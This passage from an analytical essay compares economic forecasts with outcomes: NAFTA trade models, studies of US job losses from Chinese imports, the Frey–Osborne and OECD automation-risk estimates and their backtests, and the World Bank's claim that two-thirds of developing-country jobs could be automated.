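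Only the last of these is much better than guessing, and even there actual growth was far greater than Sobarzo had predicted. Some individual errors were very large. Canadian exports of chemicals to the United States, for example, doubled relative to Canada's GDP, while Brown, Deardorff and Stern had expected them to fall by 3%. Kehoe, who had worked on one of the models himself, said that the correlations "average about zero" in *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms*, a summary of a speech he gave at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas.

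He blamed the way the models handle goods that countries barely trade. The modellers inferred what each country was good at from its existing trade, and assumed that this trade would grow by a percentage that depended on the tariff cut and the elasticity. Suppose an industry exports $90 million of well-established products and $10 million of products it has barely begun to export. A modeller who expects 10% growth in both will predict exports of $110 million. If exports of the established products grow by 10% but exports of the others rise to $50 million, the total will be $149 million.

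Something similar happened after NAFTA. About 1,300 of the 1,855 products that Canada could sell to Mexico had made up only a tenth of its exports there, and trade in such products grew the most. Kehoe, Rossbach and Ruhl found that the share of an industry's trade in little-traded products predicted growth in that industry's trade better than the Brown, Deardorff and Stern model did for all six pairs of exporter and importer. Even so, the average correlation with actual growth was only about 0.4.

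Three USITC economists, Fox, Shikher and Tsigas (2015), defended the method in *Predicting the effects of NAFTA with the BDS, GTAP, and EK models*. They put pre-NAFTA data into GTAP, the widely used model on which Ianchovichina and Martin had based theirs. Across 32 trade flows between the three NAFTA countries, the predicted changes correlated at 0.86 with the actual ones, compared with 0.31 for the Brown, Deardorff and Stern model. They left out trade between Canada and Mexico, which none of the models could explain.

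Their test is the best evidence in favour of the World Bank's approach, since it used nearly the same model. It is weaker evidence than a forecast would have been, because they ran it long after the event and filled a gap in the data on trade barriers with figures from 1999–2001. A high correlation is also little evidence that the model predicted the size of the changes correctly. US imports grew by 46% relative to GDP between 1989 and 2008, while the effect of NAFTA estimated with GTAP was 8%. Other causes of growth in trade explain part of that gap.

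All these tests concern trade. Nobody could test GTAP's prediction for total employment the same way, because its users normally hold employment fixed. Fox and colleagues note that later studies found that NAFTA had only a small effect on employment, as the early modellers had supposed. The assumption that trade would leave employment unchanged mattered much more in the case of China.

### The jobs that Chinese imports displaced

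The United States had 17.3 million manufacturing jobs in 2000 and 13.9 million in 2007, before the financial crisis. Total employment grew over the same years, and unemployment in 2007 was only 4.6%. Full employment looked like a reasonable assumption at the national level, but economists found the damage by comparing places within the country.

The best-known comparison is *The China Syndrome* (2013), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson. They divided the mainland United States into 722 local labour markets and measured each one's "exposure" to Chinese competition as the growth in Chinese imports per worker. This is different from the exposure of tasks to a technology. If American imports of Chinese furniture grow by $1 billion, they assign $50 million of that growth to an area with 5% of the country's furniture workers. If the area has 50,000 workers in all, its exposure rises by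 $1,000 per worker.

Imports might rise in an area's industries for reasons unrelated to China, such as a boom in American demand or the failure of badly run American firms. To isolate the part of the rise caused by China, Autor, Dorn and Hanson used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries in the same industries. If Chinese sales of a product were growing in all these countries, China had probably become better at making it.

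In "The China Syndrome" (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade reduced local manufacturing employment by about 0.6% of the working-age population, or about 450 jobs in an area with 75,000 people of working age. They attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007, or about 1.5 million jobs, to Chinese competition.

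Daron Acemoglu, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Brendan Price extended the count in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016). They compared 392 manufacturing industries between 1999 and 2011 and estimated that direct competition from Chinese goods eliminated 560,000 jobs, about a tenth of the 5.8 million lost in American manufacturing. When a furniture factory closes, it also stops buying timber and haulage, and including such suppliers raised the loss to 2.0 million jobs across the economy. A separate estimate from local labour markets, which also captures the effect on shops and restaurants when laid-off workers spend less, was 2.4 million. That averages 200,000 jobs a year over 12 years in an economy with more than 130 million, which helps to explain why the losses did not stand out in national figures.

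In a 2014 study, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Jae Song used social security records to follow individual workers from 1992 to 2007. Workers in industries relatively exposed to Chinese competition earned less over the whole period than similar workers in less exposed industries, by almost half of one year's pay.

*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that the areas hit hardest by Chinese competition still had lower employment rates and incomes in 2019, although China's gains in the American market had levelled off around 2010. Economists had expected such losses to fade as people moved to new jobs or new towns. Over the full period, Chinese competition reduced the share of adults working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points. About 86% of that loss appeared as a fall in the share of adults with any job, which means relatively few of the lost factory jobs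 were offset by jobs in other sectors.

### Lower estimates and new service jobs

All these local studies measure how much worse one area did than another, so they cannot directly show how many jobs the whole country lost. Suppose an exposed town loses 100 jobs while an unexposed city gains 50 because cheap Chinese parts help its firms expand. The comparison shows a gap of 150 jobs, although the country has lost only 50. To estimate a national total from local gaps, economists have to assume something about what happened in the least exposed places. Studies of robots that use the same design have the same weakness.

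Several teams therefore looked for jobs that trade had created. *US Exports and Employment* (2019), by Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma and Yuan Xu, confirmed that Chinese imports had destroyed American jobs, but found that growth in American exports to the whole world had created almost as many between 1991 and 2007. Many of those exports would have grown without China, so this finding does not measure the net effect of trade with China. In 2018, Zhi Wang, Shang-Jin Wei and colleagues included the firms that buy Chinese parts and materials, and concluded that trade with China had raised local employment overall.

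In *The Impact of Chinese Trade on U.S. Employment* (2019), Nicholas Bloom, Kyle Handley, André Kurmann and Philip Luck used confidential census records of firms and found large job losses in manufacturing and offsetting gains in services. Many of the gains were within large companies that closed factories while hiring more people in design, research, management and wholesaling. But the factories had often been in the South and the Midwest, and the new jobs were more often on the coasts and went to better-educated people, so laid-off factory workers were unlikely to get them.

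*Trade and Labor Market Dynamics* (2019), by Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro, gives another lower estimate, from a general equilibrium model in which workers could be without a job and faced barriers to changing industry or moving between states. It estimates that China's rise eliminated 550,000 American manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, while leaving the country as a whole slightly better off. General equilibrium models can therefore be used to estimate how many workers are displaced, if their users choose assumptions that allow for displacement.

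| Study | Period | What it counts | Estimated effect on US jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) | 1990–2007 | Manufacturing, from local comparisons | −1.5 million |
| Acemoglu and co-authors (2016) | 1999–2011 | Industries in direct competition | −0.56 million |
| Acemoglu and co-authors (2016) | 1999–2011 | All jobs, including suppliers | −2.0 million |
| Acemoglu and co-authors (2016) | 1999–2011 | All jobs, from local comparisons | −2.4 million |
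| Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2019) | 2000–2007 | Manufacturing, from a model with costly moves | −0.55 million |
| Bloom and co-authors (2019) | Mainly 2000–2007 | Manufacturing and services together | Losses and gains roughly offset |

All of the studies found that Chinese competition displaced factory workers. Their estimates range from about half a million to one and a half million jobs, partly because they cover different years. The studies differ much more on total employment, and it is still uncertain whether the whole economy ended up with fewer jobs.

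*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on where the new service jobs went, using government records from 2000 to 2019 to follow both places and workers. After 2010, the number of jobs in the exposed areas more than recovered, although manufacturing shrank further and the share of residents in work stayed low. Young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs accounted for almost all of the recovery, and few former factory workers moved into the growing industries. Autor and colleagues write that the existing workers "age in place", mostly still employed but without fully regaining their lost earnings. The shock also made people less likely to move into or out of the affected areas.

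This evidence almost directly tests the assumption in Ianchovichina and Martin's World Bank model that workers would move freely between non-farm industries. The number of jobs in exposed places did eventually change somewhat as the model assumed, after ten years or more. The assumption is therefore tolerable if judged by the number of jobs in a town in 2019. But most of the people who worked in the town's factories in 2000 did not switch industries, so the assumption does not hold for them.

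### China's entry or China's whole rise?

Defenders of the early forecasts can object that this comparison is unfair because the modellers estimated only the effects of the terms of WTO entry. The China shock studies measure the effects of everything that made Chinese exports grow, including China's market reforms, the movement of many millions of people from farms to cities, and foreign firms' investment in Chinese factories. Much of this began before 2001 and would have continued if China had stayed outside the WTO.

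Comparing a model's forecasts with what happened can make a sound model look wrong if the policy it covers was only a small part of what happened. Kehoe (2014) gives an example in *The Challenge of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reform*, the slides for his Dallas speech. Spain joined the European Community and introduced a value-added tax in 1986, and Kehoe and his colleagues later checked a model of the effects. When he included only the new policies, the model's results for consumer prices had a correlation of −0.08 with the actual changes. When he added other events of that year, such as the fall in the price of oil, the correlation rose to 0.94.

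The objection is a good defence of the USITC's 6.9% estimate. USITC staff studied Chinese tariff cuts, and nobody has shown that those cuts alone affected American imports much more than the staff estimated.

The claim that entry as a whole would barely affect American industry is harder to defend, because the staff left out the effect of removing the threat of higher tariffs. Before 2001, Congress voted every year on whether to keep charging China the low tariffs that most countries paid. A vote against would have raised tariffs on Chinese goods by an average of more than 30 percentage points. Congress always renewed the low rates, so actual tariffs hardly changed when China joined, but the threat disappeared. Firms that had hesitated to build factories in China or close American ones could now go ahead.

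Justin Pierce and Peter Schott found in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (2016) that American industries where the threatened tariff increases had been largest lost the most jobs after 2001. The same industries in the European Union, which had not threatened such increases, did not show this pattern. Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão estimated in 2017 that the end of the threat accounted for over a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005. American imports from China grew by about $143 billion in those years, so entry itself would account for almost $50 billion, more than ten times the USITC's $4.4 billion.

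The defence does not hold for the World Bank's employment results. Ianchovichina and Martin did include China's wider rise in their projection to 2007. They assumed that its capital stock would grow by 174% in ten years and its skilled workforce by 50%, which is partly why their export forecast was so close. The model would still have shown full employment in North America if they had assumed growth twice as fast.

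### What the institutions said about displaced workers

The institutions knew that trade could hurt workers, but this knowledge came from different economists than those who made the model forecasts. The first chapter of the OECD's 2005 *Employment Outlook* used surveys of people who had lost their jobs to examine how large the costs of adjusting to trade were. Workers from the industries most open to foreign competition tended to be older and less educated than other displaced workers, and to have spent longer with one employer. Only about half of those in Europe, and a little under two-thirds of those in the United States, had found work by the time they were surveyed. Roughly a quarter of the Americans who found work took pay cuts of more than 30%.

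Eight years before *The China Syndrome* was published, the OECD found no simple link between a country's openness to trade and its total employment, but it considered the harm from trade serious for a minority of workers. It was right that particular people would suffer large losses even if national employment held up, though it did not forecast how many jobs would be lost. The next chapter of the same volume described how regional gaps in employment persisted because few people moved. If the OECD had combined the two arguments, it would have had much of the explanation for the China shock.

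The IMF looked at pay more than at lost jobs. A chapter on the globalisation of labour in its April 2007 *World Economic Outlook* estimated that the number of workers effectively competing in the world economy had quadrupled since 1980 and might more than double again by 2050. Workers' share of national income in rich countries had fallen by about seven percentage points since the early 1980s. The IMF's economists thought technology had contributed more to the fall than trade and immigration. They recommended better education, more flexible labour markets and a safety net for those who lost out. American manufacturing had lost more than three million jobs in the previous seven years, but the chapter did not estimate how many were lost because of trade.

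The institutions changed their emphasis after the local studies appeared. Autor, Dorn and Hanson argued in *The China shock*, a review of this research, that China's rise had challenged much of what economists believed about how labour markets adjust to trade. In 2017 the IMF, the World Bank and the WTO jointly published *Making Trade an Engine of Growth for All*. They still held that trade raised incomes overall, but accepted that its costs were often concentrated in particular places, could be harsh, and had too often lasted a long time. They called for retraining, help with finding work, and income support for displaced workers, and said governments should plan this help in advance.

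That advice came about sixteen years after China joined the WTO and seven years after China's gains in the American market levelled off. The United States already had a programme for workers displaced by trade, Trade Adjustment Assistance, but it reached few of them. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found in 2013 that in areas hit by Chinese imports, the increase in spending on disability benefits was more than thirty times the increase in spending on the programme.

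## OECD estimates of automation risk and what happened to those jobs by 2019

By 2017, when the IMF, the World Bank and the WTO accepted that imports had done lasting harm to some places, public worry had already returned to machines. Much of it came from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They looked at whether machines could do the jobs that Americans held in 2010 and ignored any new jobs.

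The OECD published two much lower estimates, in 2016 and 2018. In 2021, two of its economists compared the 2018 estimate with changes in employment since 2012.

### How 70 labels became 47% of jobs

Frey and Osborne started from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks of each occupation and the abilities it requires. They matched it to official employment figures, which gave them 702 occupations covering 138 million jobs, about 97% of the total.

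Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 of the occupations in their study, choosing the ones they felt most confident about. They read each occupation's description and labelled it 1 (automatable) or 0 (not automatable), asking whether the best computer-controlled equipment could do the job's tasks if enough data were available. An occupation got a 1 only if they thought machines could do all of its tasks. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, counted 37 occupations labelled 1.

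To score the other 632, they needed measures that applied to every occupation. They believed that three kinds of work would remain hard for machines for another decade or two: perceiving and handling irregular objects, creative work, and work that depends on social intelligence. They therefore represented each occupation by nine O\*NET ratings related to these kinds of work, including manual dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. On the dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges quickly is medium and open-heart surgery is high.

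They then trained a classifier, an algorithm that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. It gives each occupation a score, f, which is higher the more its nine numbers resemble those of occupations labelled 1. A standard formula converts the score into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 2 gives 88%, and a score of −2 gives 12%. Frey and Osborne applied the classifier to all 702 occupations, including the original 70, so that they could use the general pattern to correct labels that looked like mistakes.

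Finally, they added up the jobs in each risk group. Occupations with a probability of automation above 70% accounted for 47% of American employment, those between 30% and 70% for 19%, and the rest for 33%. They put all the jobs in an occupation in the same group, so an occupation with a million workers added a million jobs to the high-risk total if its probability was 71% and none if it was 69%.

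The researchers tested the classifier by training it on half of the labels and checking it against the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. This is good evidence that the labels were consistent, but not that they were correct. If the researchers were too optimistic about driverless vehicles, for example, the classifier would have spread that error to every occupation with similar ratings. When Walsh asked other people about the same 70 occupations, specialists in AI and robotics named fewer at risk than non-specialists did.

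### Scoring jobs instead of occupations

The first OECD estimate came from three economists at ZEW, a German research institute. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) argued that machines usually take over tasks, not whole occupations, and that people with the same job title often do different tasks. They therefore proposed a task-based approach to replace Frey and Osborne's method, which they called occupation-based.

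"The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries" used data from the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which asks workers what they do in their jobs. The paper matched the Oxford probabilities to American respondents, estimated how the probability varied with the tasks that people reported, and used the result to score individual jobs in 21 countries. The share of jobs with a high probability of automation averaged 9%, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

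Bookkeeping clerks show how the two methods differ. Frey and Osborne gave them a 98% probability of automation, so in a group of 100 clerks, all count as high-risk. But according to Arntz and colleagues, only 24% of American bookkeeping clerks did their work without any teamwork or face-to-face contact. Suppose that a model gives those 24 clerks a probability of 80% and the rest 60%. The number of high-risk jobs then falls from 100 to 24, while the average probability falls only from 98% to about 65%.

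Nedelkoska and Quintini published the OECD's second estimate in 2018, in *Automation, skills use and training*. They went back to the 70 original occupation labels and used Canadian survey data, which recorded occupations in fine detail, to find people who worked in those occupations. They estimated how the labels related to these people's answers about their work, then used that relationship to score jobs in 32 countries (Quintini, 2019, slides).

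| Estimate | Countries | What it scores | Jobs at high risk | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne (2013) | 1 | Whole occupations | 47% | 47% |
| Arntz and colleagues (2016, 2017) | 21 | Individual jobs | 9% | 9% |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) | 32 | Individual jobs | 14% | 10% |

National figures in the 2018 estimate ranged from about 6% in Norway to about a third in the Slovak Republic. Quintini compared each country with Canada and found that about 70% of the differences came from what people did within the same industry, and about 30% from the mix of industries. IZA World of Labor (2018), a research service, similarly noted that teenagers and adults with the same job title did different work, and that the risk was highest for teenagers' jobs.

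*Training, Automation, and Wages* (Falck, Guo and colleagues, 2024) has since confirmed that automation risk differs widely within occupations, using answers from more than 90,000 workers in 37 countries. Workers' individual risk overlapped somewhat even between the occupations with the highest and lowest average scores.

### How much the lower figures corrected

The fall from 47% to 9% seems to show that most of the threatened jobs were safe. *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017) supported that reading with American data. It found 38% of jobs at high risk when it scored whole occupations, and 9% when it allowed for differences in tasks within occupations.

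*The Future of Employment Revisited* (2021) disputes this explanation. Researchers repeated the Oxford exercise with Austrian experts and concluded that much of the disagreement between earlier estimates came from the choice of statistical model. If survey answers are only a rough guide to whether a machine could do a job, a model will give most jobs a middling probability of automation, and few will pass the 70% threshold for high risk. The share of high-risk jobs can then fall sharply without any new evidence about what machines can do.

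The OECD's results are consistent with this objection. The OECD estimated that 14% of jobs had a probability of automation above 70%, and another 32% had a probability between 50% and 70%. A cut-off of 50% would have raised the OECD's share to 46%, although it would also have raised the Oxford share. The Economist's *A study finds nearly half of jobs are vulnerable to automation* combined the two groups, which came to 210 million jobs in 32 countries.

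Both OECD estimates also depended on the Oxford group's 2013 judgements about the technology. The OECD corrected how Frey and Osborne had extended those judgements to other jobs, but did not independently reassess the technology.

Both figures estimated how many jobs could technically be automated, not how many would be lost. ZEW's *Digitisation Challenges Far Fewer Jobs in the OECD Than Expected* described the 9% as jobs that would be "technically automatable" within two decades. The OECD (2018) was less careful with the 14%, writing in a brief for policymakers that "only one in seven jobs may be lost to automation". A trade publication went further with the headline *OECD says automation will end 14 per cent of jobs* (2018).

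### What happened between 2012 and 2019

In the OECD's backtest, *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, Georgieff and Milanez (2021) compared the 2018 risk estimates with the growth of 38 broad occupations in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. The estimates described jobs as they were in about 2012. The OECD published the main results in a policy brief with the same title (2021).

Employment grew by an unweighted average of 12%, which counts a small occupation such as skilled forestry and fishing as much as sales. Weighted by the number of workers in each occupation, growth averaged 8.4%. In Finland, employment fell by 2% on the unweighted measure but rose by 3.3% on the weighted one. This explains why the OECD wrote in one place that employment had grown in all the countries and in another that it had grown in nearly all.

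The occupations in the riskier half grew by an average of 6%, compared with 18% for those in the safer half, again without weighting. The fastest-growing occupation, information and communications technology (ICT) professionals, was in the safer half and grew by 51.3%. Most of the gap remains without it, because the rest of that half still grew by about 16%. Fifteen of the 19 riskier occupations grew more slowly than average, compared with nine of the 19 safer ones.

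Six occupations shrank, including clerical support workers outside the main clerical groups (down 13.5%), handicraft and printing workers, metal and machinery workers, skilled farm workers and sales workers. The OECD described all six as high-risk, although sales workers were slightly below average for risk in its own ranking.

The OECD concluded that its estimates had been "good predictors" of employment growth by occupation. That is fair for the broad ranking of occupations, but it does not confirm the 14% figure.

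Job tenure, the time workers have spent with their current employer, also fell in riskier occupations. After adjustment for the ageing of the workforce, it fell by about one month over the seven years for every ten percentage points of additional risk. The effect was strongest among older workers. Shorter tenure suggests less secure jobs, but it may also mean that more people left voluntarily as the job market improved.

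In 2012, 74% of workers with a low level of education were in the half of occupations at higher risk of automation, compared with 53% of those with a mid-level education and 13% of the highly educated. Despite this greater risk, the employment rate of low-educated people kept pace with that of other groups, mainly because there were fewer of them, as their share of the working-age population fell by four percentage points.

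A group's employment rate can hold steady while the group loses jobs, if the group itself shrinks. Suppose that 1,000 people in a region have little education and 600 of them have jobs. If some retire and the young people who replace them have stayed longer at school, the group might shrink to 900 and its jobs to 540. Its employment rate would still be 60%, although it would have 60 fewer jobs. The share of low-educated workers who were in the six occupations at highest risk of automation also rose, by 5.9%.

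### Growth in the riskiest occupation

Food preparation assistants, who do simple work such as washing up and preparing ingredients, had the highest estimated risk of automation. The OECD estimated that 50.1% of their jobs were at high risk, compared with an average of 18% across the 38 occupations. Yet between 2012 and 2019, only employment of ICT professionals grew faster. Employment of assemblers, who had the third-highest risk, also grew faster than average, as did employment of personal service workers and of general and keyboard clerks.

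Part of the explanation may be how the OECD made its estimate. Quintini's slides include a warning of a "potential over-estimate at low end", which may apply to kitchen work. Alternatively, the score may have been right about the technology, but restaurants may have had little reason to buy it. A machine that washes and chops saves little money if it replaces someone on a low wage. People were also eating out more as the economy recovered. The employment figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

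In the Oxford paper, Frey and Osborne expected computers to shift from replacing mainly middle-paid workers to replacing mainly low-paid, low-skilled ones. The OECD also found that risk fell steadily as pay rose. But some of the occupations that shrank after 2012, such as printing and metalwork, were middle-paid ones that computers had been affecting for decades, while several low-paid service occupations grew quickly. Low-paid cleaners and farm labourers did worse than average, but overall the results give little sign that this shift had happened.

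### Two versions of the country result

The OECD also compared whole countries, and described the result in two ways. In the PDF of its policy brief, it wrote that countries with a higher automation risk in 2012 "did not experience lower employment growth". On the brief's web page, it wrote that they had experienced higher growth. The abstract of Georgieff and Milanez's working paper makes neither comparison and reports "no support for net job destruction at the broad country level". A later OECD chapter, Hyee's *Technological change and the labour market*, uses both of the brief's versions to describe their study.

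The two statements are compatible, but the weaker one is safer to repeat. The OECD says it held after accounting for differences in wealth, taxes, regulation and labour market policies, but does not claim this for the stronger one in the brief. With only 21 countries, a few fast-growing ones could produce a positive relationship by themselves.

The OECD suggested that automation might have raised productivity, lowered prices and so increased demand for workers. As evidence, it showed that productivity had grown faster in countries where the risk of automation was higher. But countries such as Slovakia started out poorer than Norway and could grow quickly by adopting methods that richer countries already used. Their productivity would probably have risen faster even if machines had not displaced any workers.

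The OECD also found that countries that added more industrial robots did not have slower employment growth. This is slightly better evidence because it concerns machines that firms had actually bought, but industries may have bought robots because they were growing.

### What else could explain the slower growth

The backtest has no counterfactual, and the two halves differed in more than automation risk. Several of the riskier occupations were in manufacturing, where foreign competition and offshoring also reduced employment. Many of the safer ones were in health care, teaching and professional services, where demand grew as populations aged and incomes rose. A score that separated factory and farm work from professional work could have produced a similar gap even if it had nothing to do with automation.

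The 2012 starting date is also a problem, because many countries were still recovering from the financial crisis, and those that had lost the most jobs gained the most afterwards. The OECD found that this did not explain the country result, because the hardest-hit countries were not the ones with the highest automation risk. But that check does not remove the recovery's effect from the comparison of occupations. Rapid growth from a low base can hide job losses from automation, and firms may postpone job cuts until the next downturn, as they often did with earlier office and factory technology.

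A fairer test would compare the scores with a simple forecast that existing trends would continue. Office clerks and metal and machinery workers had already lost employment share between 1993 and 2010, so someone making that forecast in 2012 would also have identified several of the occupations that later shrank, without asking any experts about machine learning. To establish that the scores were useful, the OECD would have to show that they improved on this forecast. The Oxford scores had already failed a similar test by Coelli and Borland.

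The OECD calculated the scores when most of the period was over, so they were not a true forecast. But they relied on expert judgements made in 2013, and the method did not use later employment figures, so there is no sign that the OECD fitted the scores to the outcome.

### American checks on the Oxford scores

In a 2022 article in the *Monthly Labor Review*, Michael Handel of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics examined 27 occupations that well-known works on automation had used as examples of vulnerable jobs. Total employment in these occupations grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, slightly more than the 6.6% for all American jobs.

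Handel separated ten occupations that earlier computers had barely affected, such as truck drivers and cleaners, from 17 that older technology might also have changed. If robots and AI had begun a new wave of displacement, it should have been clearest in the first ten, but employment in those grew by 13.9%. Employment in the other 17 grew by only 2.7%, which suggests that ordinary software and the internet were still limiting employment more than robots and AI were.

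His study tests the examples in the literature and not the Oxford scores, but some of the same occupations appear in both.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Change in US jobs, 2008–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | −50.9% |
| Loan officers | 98% | −3.5% |
| Cashiers | 97% | +2.8% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 94% | +13.7% |
| Labourers and freight handlers | 85% | +27.5% |
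| Heavy truck drivers | 79% | +8.9% |
| Computer programmers | 48% | −41.3% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | +49.4% |
| Reporters and journalists | 11% | −28.3% |

The scores did not predict the loss of reporters' jobs, which came as newspapers lost readers and advertising to the internet. A measure of technical potential will miss such losses, because a newspaper can cut its staff even if no machine can write an article. The fall in programmers' jobs may partly reflect changes in how the government defined occupations. The table is only a rough check, because the examples are not a random sample and the period began five years before the Oxford paper appeared.

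Handel also calculated how unusual a loss of 47% would be. An occupation that shrinks by a quarter each decade loses 44% of its jobs over two decades. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15% of American occupations shrank that quickly, and those occupations had held 9% of the jobs. He treated the Oxford figure as a forecast of falling employment, which it was not, but his comparison shows how extreme such a forecast would have been.

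In *Oops*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, compared the scores themselves with job growth from 2013 to 2021. It found a negative correlation of only 0.26, so differences in the scores accounted for about 7% of the differences in growth. The number of insurance underwriters, who had one of the highest scores, grew by 16.4%. The article is brief, misdescribes how the scores were made and treats the 47% figure as a prediction of job losses, so it deserves less weight than Coelli and Borland's study. Both suggest that the scores are a weak guide to individual occupations. The OECD may have found a clearer pattern partly because it used 38 broad groups, within which many individual errors cancel out.

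### Frey and Osborne's defence

Frey and Osborne can answer most of these criticisms by repeating that they estimated the potential for automation, not job losses. In the original paper, they explained that cheap labour could make machines unprofitable, regulation and public opposition could delay them, and technical progress was hard to predict. They also acknowledged that their method did not account for workers moving to other tasks when a machine took over part of their job.

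*Automation and occupational mobility* (2019) draws the same distinction, but "for simplicity" its simulation of how displaced workers move between occupations treats each score as the share of an occupation's jobs that machines will take over. Its unemployment results therefore describe a scenario and should not count as a forecast by Frey and Osborne.

Frey and Osborne's defence is convincing for the 47%, because employment growth since 2013 does not refute an estimate of what machines could do. But the defence also makes the estimate almost impossible to refute, since they wrote that one could tell whether an occupation was truly automatable only after somebody had automated it, at "some indeterminate point in the future".

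Frey and Osborne's statements about timing are harder to defend. They described the jobs at risk as ones that could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two", and suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline. They expected a first wave in which machines would probably replace most transport and logistics workers and the bulk of office support staff. This had not happened by 2019. Employment of drivers and mobile plant operators had grown more slowly than average in the 21 countries the OECD studied, but it had still risen. The ten-year version of the timeline ended in 2023, while the twenty-year version runs until 2033 and cannot yet be judged.

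The judgements behind the scores have also become dated. The Oxford group and the OECD had put low-paid workers at greatest risk, but *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) found that scores published since 2020 generally rate better-paid occupations as more exposed to AI. For *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, OECD researchers asked AI experts to rate about 100 separate skills and abilities instead of relying again on the 70 labels from 2013.

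## The World Bank's estimate that two-thirds of jobs in developing countries could be automated

The OECD's scores covered mostly rich countries, but the World Bank had already applied Frey and Osborne's probabilities to poorer ones. Its flagship *World Development Report 2016*, on the internet and development, said that two-thirds of all jobs in developing countries "could be susceptible to automation in coming decades, from a pure technological standpoint". That was higher than Frey and Osborne's 47%. The report put the share for the United States and Europe at between 50% and 60%.

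On the same page, however, the report forecast that large-scale net job destruction "should not be a concern for most developing countries in the short term". Wages were low, much of the work needed manual dexterity, and only about a third of urban workers in the countries surveyed used a computer at work. The report did include cases of software displacing people, such as at Pakistan's central bank, where automation had made 3,000 of 12,000 employees redundant.

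The two-thirds estimate measures technical potential, and it has no time horizon that anyone could check because neither "coming decades" nor "the short term" has an end date.

### How the World Bank reached two-thirds

World Bank staff took Frey and Osborne's probability of automation for each occupation and weighted it by the number of people who worked in it. The World Bank's two-thirds is therefore an average probability, whereas Frey and Osborne's 47% for America is the share of jobs in occupations that scored above 70%, which they classed as high risk. The two figures are not directly comparable. If half of a country's workers were in occupations with a score of 90% and half in occupations with a score of 50%, the average would be 70%, but only 50% of jobs would be at high risk.

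The World Bank charted the results for about 40 countries. India's share was 69%, Thailand's 72%, China's 77% and Ethiopia's 85%, the highest. About two-thirds of Ethiopians worked in farming, and Frey and Osborne had given American crop labourers a probability of 87%, which probably explains much of the Ethiopian figure. But a machine that can harvest a large, flat American field may be useless on a small Ethiopian plot, and the farmer could not afford it.

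The *Global Automation Atlas*, a newer set of estimates that accounts for conditions in each country, gives nearly the opposite picture of the poorest places. The share of tasks it counts as economically exposed ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China, and rises strongly with income. Its levels are not comparable with the World Bank's 2016 figures, because it counts tasks instead of jobs and covers newer technology. But the rankings differ enough to suggest that the World Bank's highest estimates were for countries where automation was least likely to be economically worthwhile.

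### The adjustment for slow adoption

Because poor countries get new machines late, the World Bank published a second, lower figure for each country. It used research by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn on adoption lags, the years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. Comin and Hobijn had studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found an average lag of 45 years, with shorter lags for newer inventions. The World Bank assumed that countries that had been slow to adopt earlier technologies would also be slow to automate, so it reduced the share of their jobs it counted as automatable. On the chart, Ethiopia's share falls from 85% to less than half.

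The chart's title mentions lower wages as well as slower adoption, but its notes describe an adjustment for past adoption lags only. Wages therefore affect the estimate only to the extent that they delayed earlier technologies. A direct adjustment would have compared the cost of machines with the cost of workers in each country, which the World Bank did not do. A machine that costs $20,000 a year and does the work of two people saves money where each earns $30,000 but loses money where each earns $2,000.

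A more basic problem is that the World Bank used a lag, which is a number of years, to adjust a percentage. Suppose machines could do 80% of a country's jobs and the country adopts technologies 30 years after the leaders. The share of jobs that employers there could automate is then close to zero today and 80% some decades later. A figure such as 45% applies at some point in between, but the World Bank did not say when. The adjusted figures were more realistic than the unadjusted ones but no easier to check, because the notes to the chart also omit the formula and refer readers to a background paper that was still unpublished.

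### How "could" became "will"

Almost everyone who repeated the estimate used the unadjusted figures. In October 2016 Jim Yong Kim, then the World Bank's president, spoke at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. According to the transcript from Brookings (2016), he said that research "has predicted" that automation threatened 69% of jobs in India, 77% in China and 85% in Ethiopia. He added "If this is true", but gave no dates and did not mention the adjusted figures. The Indian news site Rediff (2016) reported the percentages within two days. A few months later, Brookings' *Jobs and Automation* (2017) showed the adjusted and unadjusted figures side by side and called the situation "not necessarily dire".

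Kim dropped the remaining caution in April 2017, at the press conference that opened the spring meetings of the World Bank and the IMF. He said that two-thirds of the jobs that existed in developing countries "will be wiped out by automation" (Kim, 2017, *Opening Remarks by World Bank Group President Jim Yong Kim*). He introduced this with "We estimate", but his staff had estimated what machines could do, not how many jobs would disappear. They had also advised most developing countries not to worry about large net losses yet.

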